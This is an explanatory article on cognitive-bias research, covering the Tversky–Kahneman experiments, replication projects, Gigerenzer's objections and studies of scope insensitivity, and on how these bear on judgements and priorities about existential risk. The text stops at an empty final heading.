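# Cognitive biases, rationality training and priorities about existential risk

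## What are cognitive biases, and how did they enter the argument about existential risk?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability. People tend to err in the same direction, so averaging many people's answers does not remove the error. Psychologists attribute many biases to heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that give quick answers to hard questions. For example, people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who drives past an overturned car will therefore think, for a while, that traffic accidents are more likely than they did before, even though one wreck is almost no evidence about the accident rate.

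An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Since the early 2000s, some writers have argued that cognitive biases lead humanity to neglect such risks. Others reply that research on these biases also explains why small groups of worried people exaggerate the risks. Both sides draw on experiments that originally had nothing to do with extinction.

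### The heuristics-and-biases programme

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983) that their work together began in 1969, when Kahneman invited Tversky, a fellow psychologist, to speak at a seminar on applied psychology. A conversation about errors of judgement straight after the seminar led to a collaboration of more than thirteen years. They spent most of 1973 on one eight-page article for *Science*, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes three heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People who use representativeness judge how probable it is that a man is a librarian by how much he resembles one. People who use availability judge how probable an event is by how easily examples come to mind, so seeing an overturned car makes accidents seem more likely. Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate.

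In their experiments, subjects did a task that had a standard answer, and their responses departed from it systematically. In one, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. One group was told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group was told the reverse. The standard here is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before reading a sketch by the strength of the sketch as evidence. That strength is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second's. Instead, the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Both answered 50 per cent even for a sketch written to carry no information (a married man of thirty, able and well liked), when the right answers were 70 and 30 per cent.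 Subjects who saw no sketch gave the right answers.

The best-known anchoring experiment used a wheel of fortune. Subjects watched it stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. This is a bias whatever the true percentage was, because a random number should not affect the estimate. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which is one reason Tversky and Kahneman denied that wishful thinking or carelessness caused such results.

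Tversky and Kahneman also called the heuristics "quite useful" in general, and critics have since disputed whether all the departures are errors. Kahneman received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Remembering Daniel Kahneman*, Tversky would have shared it had he not died in 1996.

### From the laboratory to extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). He used "existential" only for risks that are global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This category is broader than extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if billions of people were still alive,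 so estimates of existential risk and extinction risk are not interchangeable.

Bostrom thought existential risk was badly neglected, with less scholarly work on it than on the dung fly. Part of his explanation was psychological. People learned their attitudes to danger by trial and error, from floods, plagues and wars, but nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so he judged that humanity's collective fear is probably out of proportion to the threat. Much of the explanation was economic, though. Protection from extinction is a global public good, which benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it. Markets tend to undersupply such goods even when every buyer judges the danger correctly, so neglect is weak evidence of bias.

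He was cautious about the experimental findings. He suggested that people have a "good-story bias". Films and novels make some futures feel familiar, so people overestimate the risk of catastrophes that make good plots and underestimate dull ones, such as humanity dying out suddenly with no heroes or invaders. Correcting for this bias would mainly shift probability from some existential risks to others, though it might also raise the total. He called the wider data on risk estimation ambiguous. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, yet one study found that the public overestimates many everyday risks to their own health, and another found estimates consistent with rational judgement. He warned that even firm results about personal risks would not transfer easily to existential ones. He thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability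 of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he presented this as a subjective opinion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the connection at much greater length in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. His draft of August 2006 bears the name of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where he worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The finished chapter came out in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wanted people who estimate such risks to know which errors estimators make. He also wanted to answer people who sometimes asked him why, if some existential risk is real, so few people are doing anything about it.

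His opening example serves the first purpose. An assessor asks the world's expert on an imaginary explosive for a best guess at the radio signal that would set it off, and then for upper and lower limits. The expert starts from the guess and moves outwards, but stops too soon, when the numbers begin to sound improbable. The limits end up too close together, so everyone feels safer than they should. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early and influential assessment of American nuclear power, used the same order of questions.

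The chapter covers ten topics:

| Topic | Evidence | Yudkowsky's inference about global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones; their errors track newspaper coverage | Nobody remembers an extinction, so people may put its probability too low |
| Hindsight bias | Students who learned how a conflict of 1814 ended rated that ending more predictable than other students did | People underrate what it would have cost to prevent past disasters |
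| "Black Swans" (rare, huge events) | Cases from finance, such as a hedge fund that lost over $500 million in one day | People prepare for a repeat of the last surprise |
| Conjunction fallacy | 89% of 88 students ranked "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller" for a woman who sounded like a feminist | Detailed scenarios, of doom or of safety, seem likelier than they are |
| Confirmation bias | Only 21% found a simple rule for number triples; people mostly tested examples that fitted their guess | Anyone who relies on a risk estimate relies on its author having checked unwelcome results and welcome ones equally hard |
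| Anchoring and contamination | The wheel of fortune, with 15 in place of the original 10 | Films such as *Terminator* pull on forecasts |
| Affect heuristic | News of a technology's benefits lowered the risk people saw in it | Promising technologies look safer than they are |
| Scope neglect (scope insensitivity) | Willingness to pay hardly rises with the number of lives at stake | Ten times the deaths does not bring ten times the concern |
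| Overconfidence | 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside ranges that people gave with 98% confidence | An expert's "million to one" means little without hard data or a well-confirmed model |
| Bystander apathy | 75% of people alone reported smoke entering a room; groups of three did so 38% of the time | People see others staying calm, and nobody acts |

Yudkowsky's claim that people underestimate the risk of extinction rests on the availability heuristic. In the flood research he cites, people on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as roughly the worst that can happen. When dams stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage goes up. He concludes that people "may tend" to underestimate extinction, which lies outside all experience. He is right to hedge, because the same heuristic leads people to overestimate homicide, which newspapers report,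 and films often depict the end of the world. Tversky and Kahneman had already given an example of how availability can cause errors in both directions. An expedition seems very dangerous to someone who can picture many disasters, but someone who can't think of the real dangers will underestimate the risk.

People also misjudge the probability of combined events, and this error can likewise push estimates of risk up or down. Seven independent events with a 90 per cent chance each will all happen only 48 per cent of the time, and people guess higher. At least one of seven independent events with a 10 per cent chance each will happen 52 per cent of the time, and people guess lower. Yudkowsky treats extinction as the second kind of case, since any one of many causes would be enough. But a particular extinction scenario is a chain of events that must all occur, so people overestimate its probability.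 Yudkowsky offered his own forecast as a warning. He had once put a 90 per cent chance on the development of AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, but by the time he wrote the chapter this looked to him like "complete gibberish".

None of the experiments asked anyone about extinction, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that "there is not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks". The closest study he cited tested professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both such a break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. Yudkowsky also observed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris will discuss the end of humanity calmly, but he labelled this observation anecdotal.

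The missing experiments would be hard to run. Researchers could count how often the truth fell outside people's ranges because they could look it up, but nobody can score a probability of extinction this century that way. A critic can check whether someone's probabilities are consistent with each other, but Tversky and Kahneman thought that test too weak. A gambler who believes that tails is "due" after a run of heads can hold perfectly consistent probabilities, even though they conflict with the common knowledge that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. The chapter is therefore best read as a list of hypotheses about how people judge extinction, each worth investigating. Yudkowsky himself cautioned against using it as a source of accusations.

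### Effective altruists and rationalists

Two overlapping communities took up these arguments. One is the rationalist community, the network around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong that studies how to reason better. Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias and founded LessWrong, where the experiments in his chapter became common reference points. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists 166 responses to LessWrong's survey in 2009, 3,083 in 2016 and 558 in 2023. The counts depend heavily on how widely the organisers advertise the survey, so they give only a rough idea of the community's size.

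Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Its members practise cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as global health and AI risk, to decide where to direct those resources. They also survey one another about their conclusions. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the rankings that roughly 1,850 respondents gave in 2024.

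In 2014, more effective altruists had first heard of the movement on LessWrong than anywhere else. Ten years later, fewer than one in ten named it as their introduction. Many of the people ranking causes in the movement's early years had therefore come from a site where they could read about both cognitive bias and the dangers of AI, often from the same author.

### Where a bias can enter a priority

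A case for working to prevent a catastrophe needs estimates of how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much the work would change that probability. Bostrom used all three in 2002 to describe what makes a risk serious. Multiplying them gives the work's expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and a research programme would remove one thousandth of that risk. The programme's expected value is 0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 80,000 lives.

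Bias can push the probability down, because nobody remembers an extinction, or up, because a detailed story sounds plausible.

Scope insensitivity can lead people to underestimate how bad the loss would be. Images of apocalypse could instead lead someone to treat a disaster that humanity would recover from as final. The size of the loss also depends on a question of value, because it is enormously greater if future generations count. Bostrom (2011), in *The concept of existential risk*, holds that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Experiments on bias cannot settle whether those theories are right.

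People can also misjudge what effort achieves. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, students took 55 days to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted and 7 more than their worst-case estimate. People who plan research on catastrophes may be no better at predicting how long their work will take. On the other hand, successful prevention is easy to undervalue because no one sees the disaster it prevented.

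The priority of a possible catastrophe depends on its probability multiplied by the damage it would do and by how much can be done about it. A tenfold error in any one of these changes the result tenfold, and errors in opposite directions can roughly cancel. Good evidence that people underestimate the probability would therefore raise the priority only if they did not also overestimate the damage, or what can be done about it, by enough to offset this.

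## How solid is the research on biases?

Yudkowsky's hypotheses about extinction depend on experiments that could mislead in three ways. Other laboratories might not get the same results. The answers that researchers counted as errors might be reasonable. Or people might make the errors on laboratory problems but not when they judge something that has never happened.

### Do the effects replicate?

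In the 2010s psychologists began to repeat well-known experiments on a large scale. Many published results did not replicate, but most of the classic biases did. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported tests of 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. The table gives six of the effects. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

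| Effect | What people did | Original d | Replication d | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimated quantities, such as the height of Everest, after seeing a number far too high or too low | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 (four questions) | 100% |
| Gain or loss framing | Chose a sure result or a gamble against a disease, with outcomes worded as lives saved or as deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
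| Retrospective gambler's fallacy | Guessed how often a man had already rolled dice before he threw three sixes, or two sixes and a three | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Sunk costs | Said whether they would go to a freezing football match with a ticket that was free or paid for | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Flag priming | Answered political questions after seeing photographs with or without American flags | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
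| Currency priming | Answered questions about society on a screen with or without a faint picture of banknotes | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

Anchoring appeared in every sample on every question. The effects were larger than in the original study, but that study had a different design, so this doesn't mean that anchoring has grown stronger. The framing effect was about half its original size. The sunk-cost effect was statistically significant in only half the samples, but it was clear in the pooled data. Most samples had fewer than 200 people, too few to detect such a small effect reliably.

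The last two rows are examples of social priming, the supposed influence of a slight and irrelevant cue on people's attitudes. The original researchers had reported that a glimpse of the flag made Americans more conservative and that a picture of money made people more favourable to the existing social system. Klein and colleagues found neither effect. This bears on Yudkowsky's suggestion that films such as *Terminator* influence forecasts. People's estimates do shift towards a number they have just considered as a possible answer, but there is much less reason to think that a passing image has a similar effect. The failed replications don't refute Yudkowsky, because a two-hour film is more than a passing image, but they do mean that the anchoring experiments can't substitute for evidence about films.

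The strong record of anchoring doesn't show that every other bias on a list is well supported. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 classic and recent findings with 15,305 people, and 15 of the 28 gave a significant result in the original direction. Experiments on concern for large numbers of victims also have a mixed record.

Even a successful replication covers only the material the researchers used. In their commentary on the 2014 project, *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer urged researchers to test several versions of each story. The project's framing result came from one story about one disease. It is good evidence that this story produces the effect almost anywhere, but weaker evidence about framing in general.

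### Linda and the invasion of Poland

The conjunction fallacy has drawn the longest dispute over whether a reliable result shows an error in reasoning. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and worried about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second option.

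Every bank teller either is or is not an active feminist, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist).

The last term can't be less than zero, so P(teller and feminist) can't be greater than P(teller). The same argument shows that P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A) for any A and B, related or not. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is representativeness. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

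They then tried to rule out explanations other than faulty reasoning, such as students taking "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist. When the statement was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of 75 students still rated the conjunction as more likely. Asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent of another group picked the conjunction, although a bet on "bank teller" pays out every time the other bet does. Training helped, but 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

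Another experiment did not use the word "probable". Students could win $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never turn up without the shorter one. Of the students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, whose share of greens is closer to the die's.

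The forecasting experiment that Yudkowsky cited took place in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants. Those who judged only a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it an average probability of 0.14 per cent. Those who judged the break together with a Russian invasion of Poland gave 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. (Both are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

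The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made a remote event seem more likely than it was. Or forecasters who saw only the bare question may not have thought of Poland, and so put the chance of a break too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but both figures were low enough to make that the expected outcome. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, but warned against relying on them as the main way to estimate a probability.

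### Gigerenzer's objections

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the most persistent critic of this research, argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory (Gigerenzer 1991). In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he applied the argument to the Linda problem. In ordinary English "probable" can mean "plausible", and a feminist bank teller is the more plausible character. He also cited studies in which 20 to 50 per cent of participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not an active feminist. People who read the question in these ways are making a sensible guess about what the experimenter meant.

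He also objected to applying probability theory to Linda at all, since some statisticians hold that it concerns only repeated events. This objection is a problem for anyone who wants to argue about existential risk, because human extinction would happen only once, so on this view nobody could give it a probability, high or low. The objection also doesn't explain the $10 bet.

Gigerenzer's best evidence came from changing the question. Researchers told people that there were, say, 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The share who committed the fallacy fell from about 85 per cent to 20 per cent or less. Gigerenzer also thought that Kahneman and Tversky had no real theory of why people make such errors. They could attribute neglect of background rates to representativeness and too much reliance on those rates to anchoring, so their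 labels didn't predict which would happen. He wanted exact models of people's rules of thumb and an account of the环境 in which each rule works well.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996. They had already reported in 1983 that frequencies reduce the error, and they argued that people who see both categories side by side get a hint that one contains the other. To remove the hint, they showed each category to a different group of students. Even with frequencies, the average estimate was again higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Gigerenzer countered that a person who sees only one category cannot have contradicted himself. That is true of each student, but the two groups' averages can't both be accurate.

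Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, then found another possible flaw. "And" sometimes adds groups together, as when someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together and a third person, here Barbara Mellers, collects the data. Hertwig predicted that the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" would eliminate the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*).

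Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues ran the test again with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Each participant judged only one of three descriptions, estimating how many of 100 people like Linda would fit it. The table shows the average estimates.

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
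|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, with one unrelated category to judge as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with five other categories to rank first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001 Kahneman's prediction held when people had other categories to compare. Hertwig's held when they had none, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people override the tendency to judge by resemblance. The 2021 experiment used the condition that had favoured Hertwig, with a much larger sample, and the clearer wording made no difference.

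But the same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so there was no conjunction effect. The Linda result is therefore a real error that persists even with clear wording and frequencies, but most people avoid it when they count both groups side by side, and a similar story can fail to produce it.

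### Noise, wrong standards and limited time

Gigerenzer (2018) extended this criticism in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*. His "bias bias" is the tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error, or no error at all. One of his examples is a finding Yudkowsky used, that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. It came from 39 students who estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes. When people are unsure, their estimates match the true figures only loosely, so they tend to be slightly too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common ones, even if nobody is biased in either direction.

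Hertwig and colleagues checked this in a replication by sorting the data by the estimates instead. Causes that participants put at 10 to 100 deaths a year had killed roughly 50 to 500 people. Sorted this way, the same answers look like underestimation of rare risks, so the original pattern is poor evidence of bias. However, the students' errors also tracked newspaper coverage, which random error would not explain.

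In other cases the researchers' standard was wrong. People tend to think that heads-heads-tails is likelier than heads-heads-heads, and psychologists called this a mistake because each has a one in eight chance in three tosses. But over four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and heads-heads-heads in only 3, so someone who has watched a coin for a while is right to expect heads-heads-tails more often. A gambler who thinks that tails is due after three heads is still wrong.

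Gigerenzer adds that a search of hundreds of studies found little or no evidence that people who break the rules of rational choice end up poorer, sicker or less happy. He grants that this is not evidence that their errors are harmless. Nobody could have recorded the harm in the case of extinction.

Resource-rational analysis starts from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as reasoning with the strategies that make the best use of limited time and the brain's limited computing power. The best strategy has the highest expected value after accounting for the time and effort it takes. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use this idea to reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

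Anchoring shows how a bias could pass this test. In an invented example, a person starts from an anchor 40 points away from the answer she would reach with unlimited thought. Each step of thinking halves the gap, but the effort is as bad for her as a 4-point error. The first three steps remove 20, 10 and 5 points, so they are worth taking. A fourth would remove only 2.5, so she stops 5 points short. Everyone who starts from that anchor will err towards it, but thinking for longer wouldn't be worth the effort. If accuracy mattered ten times as much, she would take three more steps and end up less than a point away.

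On this account, anchoring should shrink as the stakes rise. Yet paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. A defender could say that the payment was too small, or that more thought about the United Nations would not have helped. Such answers are too easy to give unless researchers measure the time and effort that independent thinking takes. Gigerenzer made a similar complaint about heuristics. It is also unclear why someone using their time well would start from a number they knew was random.

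### Judging something that has never happened

*Cognitive Illusion Controversy* argues that judgement should be tested in conditions that represent those in which people normally use it. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from the Linda problem about how people shop or drive, which they have practised for years. It is weaker for judgements about extinction, because nobody has past human extinctions to count or feedback on earlier guesses, so an unfamiliar question in a laboratory may be a fair model of the task. Expertise may not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank lists of symptoms by probability, and in direct comparisons an average of 91 per cent ranked two symptoms together as more probable than the less likely of the two alone.

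The anchoring results are strong enough to suggest that someone who has just seen a figure for the probability of extinction, whether 10 per cent or one in a million, will probably give an estimate closer to it. This is a reason to distrust estimates that people give after seeing a number, but not to think that estimates in general are too high or too low.

The conjunction rule applies to extinction as it does to the Linda problem. Anyone who thinks that extinction from an engineered pandemic is likelier than extinction from any cause has made a mistake. As with the forecasters in Istanbul, it takes further evidence to know whether the mistake was to overestimate the probability of the detailed scenario or to underestimate that of the general one. Arguments about AI that have many steps raise the same question. Gigerenzer's remedy is hard to apply here, because a person can picture 100 women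 like Linda but has no experience of 100 civilisations like ours.

Random error can also distort estimates of small probabilities. If the true probability of some disaster is one in 10,000, a careless answer can be far too high but only slightly too low. The average of many careless answers will therefore probably be too high, even if nobody tends to exaggerate. Wide disagreement about the probability of extinction is evidence of noise, but it is evidence of bias only if there is also reason to think the errors tend in one direction.

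If resource-rational analysis is right, some people have a better excuse for their biases than others. A passer-by who spends ten seconds on a survey question about extinction may be using that time well, though the answer may still be useless for policy. A government or research institute can spend months on the same question and, with so much at stake, would have little excuse for stopping at the first number that seemed reasonable.

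## Why does concern not grow with the number of people at risk?

Someone who knows exactly how likely two disasters are can still rank them wrongly if they don't grasp that one would kill a thousand times as many people. Scope insensitivity means that concern, or willingness to pay, grows far less than the number of lives or things at stake. Psychic numbing is psychologists' term for the way emotion fades as the number of victims grows. Some of the experiments behind these ideas have held up well since Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, and others have not.

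### Birds in oil ponds

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected a claim for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists price such harm by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, and Exxon funded a team to test whether this method works. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The team told one sample that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

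Desvousges had expected the method to pass such a simple test. The team got a similar result when they asked some people about preventing small oil spills and others about preventing all spills. A panel of experts advising the American government then required all such surveys to show that answers rise with the size of the harm.

Exxon had an obvious interest in discrediting these surveys, so evidence from other sources matters. Yudkowsky cites a study in which residents of four western states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. However, one of its authors, Daniel McFadden, had also worked for Exxon. In another study, residents of Toronto would pay only a little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. In a study of deaths from drinking water, people responded to the size of the risk, but very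 weakly: when researchers raised the stated risk 600-fold, willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23.

### Lives saved as a share of lives at risk

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) kept the number of lives saved constant and varied the number in danger. They asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small country, choosing between spending programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each with a roads programme and a jobs programme on a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The programme in the smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the one in the larger camp −0.20. When the researchers asked directly, 44 per cent of the students said it was better to save lives in the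 smaller camp and 14 per cent said the larger.

In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a plane with equipment that would purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They sent it 93 per cent of the time when the camp was small and 59 per cent of the time when it was large. These figures leave out students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp, since their preference made sense. Fear of riots or reinfection in crowded camps does not seem to explain the gap either. Such fear should have counted most against large camps with hardly any clean water, but students' preference for small camps was no stronger when camps had hardly any clean water than when they already had nearly enough.

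The third experiment put 165 students in charge of a charitable foundation. For each of three diseases, they gave the smallest number of lives a treatment must save next year to deserve $10 million. About 65 per cent required a treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. The table gives their median answers, then the results that all the students considered in a later task.

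| Deaths from the disease last year | Median number of lives required | Lives saved in the later task |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Another 28 per cent required the same number for every disease, and their median was only 100. When the students later saw all three treatments together and ranked them, a majority put the one that saved 20,000 people first, although it saved the smallest share of its disease's victims.

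Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in five samples. The plane experiment replicated both times. The comparison of spending programmes gave the opposite result all three times, with people favouring the large camp, where the 4,500 survivors were a smaller share of the population. The number of people in danger clearly affects how people judge a rescue, but whether each life matters less or more to them as that number grows depends on how researchers pose the question.

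### One child or eleven million people

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), 121 people on a university campus earned $5 for a survey and then read an appeal from Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics, such as that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food. Those who saw Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

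Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Their donations averaged $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistics. The lesson had made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. A later experiment with 159 people had a similar result. Donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and only $1.43 for both together.

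Rokia's appeal differed from the statistics in many ways besides identifying someone. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had isolated the effect of identification more cleanly. They asked for donations to build a house for a needy family, and said either that the charity had already selected the family or that it would do so later. People gave more when the family had already been selected, even though nobody learned who the family was.

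Later results are much less favourable. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia research, by Maier and colleagues, which found no support for the effect. Their best estimate was that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people. Photographs and personal stories strengthened people's feelings but did not raise the amounts they said they would give. In one study, an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 poor children drew an average of $64 with a photograph of a child and $73 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These donations were hypothetical, unlike those for Rokia, so a small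 effect on real giving remains possible.

This weakens one popular explanation for the neglect of existential risk. In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Quist draws on a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh to argue that people feel more for one identified victim than for a group, and that they feel less empathy as the potential death toll grows. If identifying a victim barely affects giving, the lack of an identified victim cannot explain much about why people neglect extinction.

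### Possible explanations

Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people respond to a mental picture. Someone who reads about the ponds imagines an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. The feeling it arouses determines the payment. This explanation fits the bird study well, but in other cases, such as drinking water, payment rises a little with the number. For those cases, they proposed that the number adds a small amount to the feeling but does not multiply it. Other researchers have suggested that people pay just enough to feel good about themselves, or that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever they are asked.

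Another explanation treats numbers of deaths like brightness or loudness. In many experiments on the senses, the perceived strength of a stimulus follows a power law:

perceived strength = k × (actual strength)^b

Here k is a constant that sets the scale, and b is usually less than one. If b is 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, a light must be four times as intense to look twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report a study of deaths in wars that found a b of 0.32, which means a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as bad.

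Suppose concern grows as the square root of deaths (b = 0.5). A disaster that kills 10 million people is a thousand times larger than one that kills 10,000, but it arouses only about 32 times the concern. With an exponent of 0.32, it would arouse only nine times as much. Saving the same number of lives also seems less valuable in a larger disaster. Cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces concern by about 13 units (√2,000 − √1,000), while cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000 reduces it by 1.6.

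A person whose concern grows more slowly than the number of deaths can rank risks in the wrong order. A 10 per cent chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of 100,000. A 0.1 per cent chance of a billion deaths has an expected toll of a million, ten times as many. If the person multiplies each probability by the square root of the deaths, the first risk scores 100 and the second about 32, so the first wrongly ranks as worse.

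However, the exponent depends on how the numbers are presented. When the researchers presented the same war casualties as deaths per day, it rose to 0.99, making people's judgements almost proportional to the numbers. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) suggests that the value people place on lives may even fall as the numbers grow. A brain-imaging study, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026), gives this limited support. Its 25 participants saw headlines about anything from one to tens of thousands of people in danger. For victims in the participants' own country, brain responses weakened as the number grew. For victims abroad, they rose and then fell. Responses grew with the number of lottery credits that participants might lose, but people naturally have more interest in their own credits. When the same participants allocated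 money to rescues, they gave larger groups more in total.

People also pay attention to proportions, perhaps because 98 per cent is easy to recognise as a lot while 150 lives has no obvious scale. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, people rated their support for new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 for a measure that would save 150 lives and 13.6 for one that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives, although the second would save fewer people.

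A related explanation is pseudo-inefficacy, the feeling that help is pointless because many other people will go without it. Statistics about millions of hungry people may have made a gift to Rokia seem too small to matter, even though it would do her just as much good. Small and colleagues accepted that this could have contributed to their results, but thought it could not easily explain why the lesson about bias also reduced giving.

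These explanations imply different reactions to extinction. If sensitivity diminishes as numbers grow, eight billion deaths will seem only slightly worse than one billion. If people respond to proportions, preventing extinction should appeal to them strongly, because it would save everyone. Yet a project that lowers the probability of extinction by a thousandth of its current value may seem too small to matter. None of these experiments tested which tendency would be stronger.

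### Is it a moral error?

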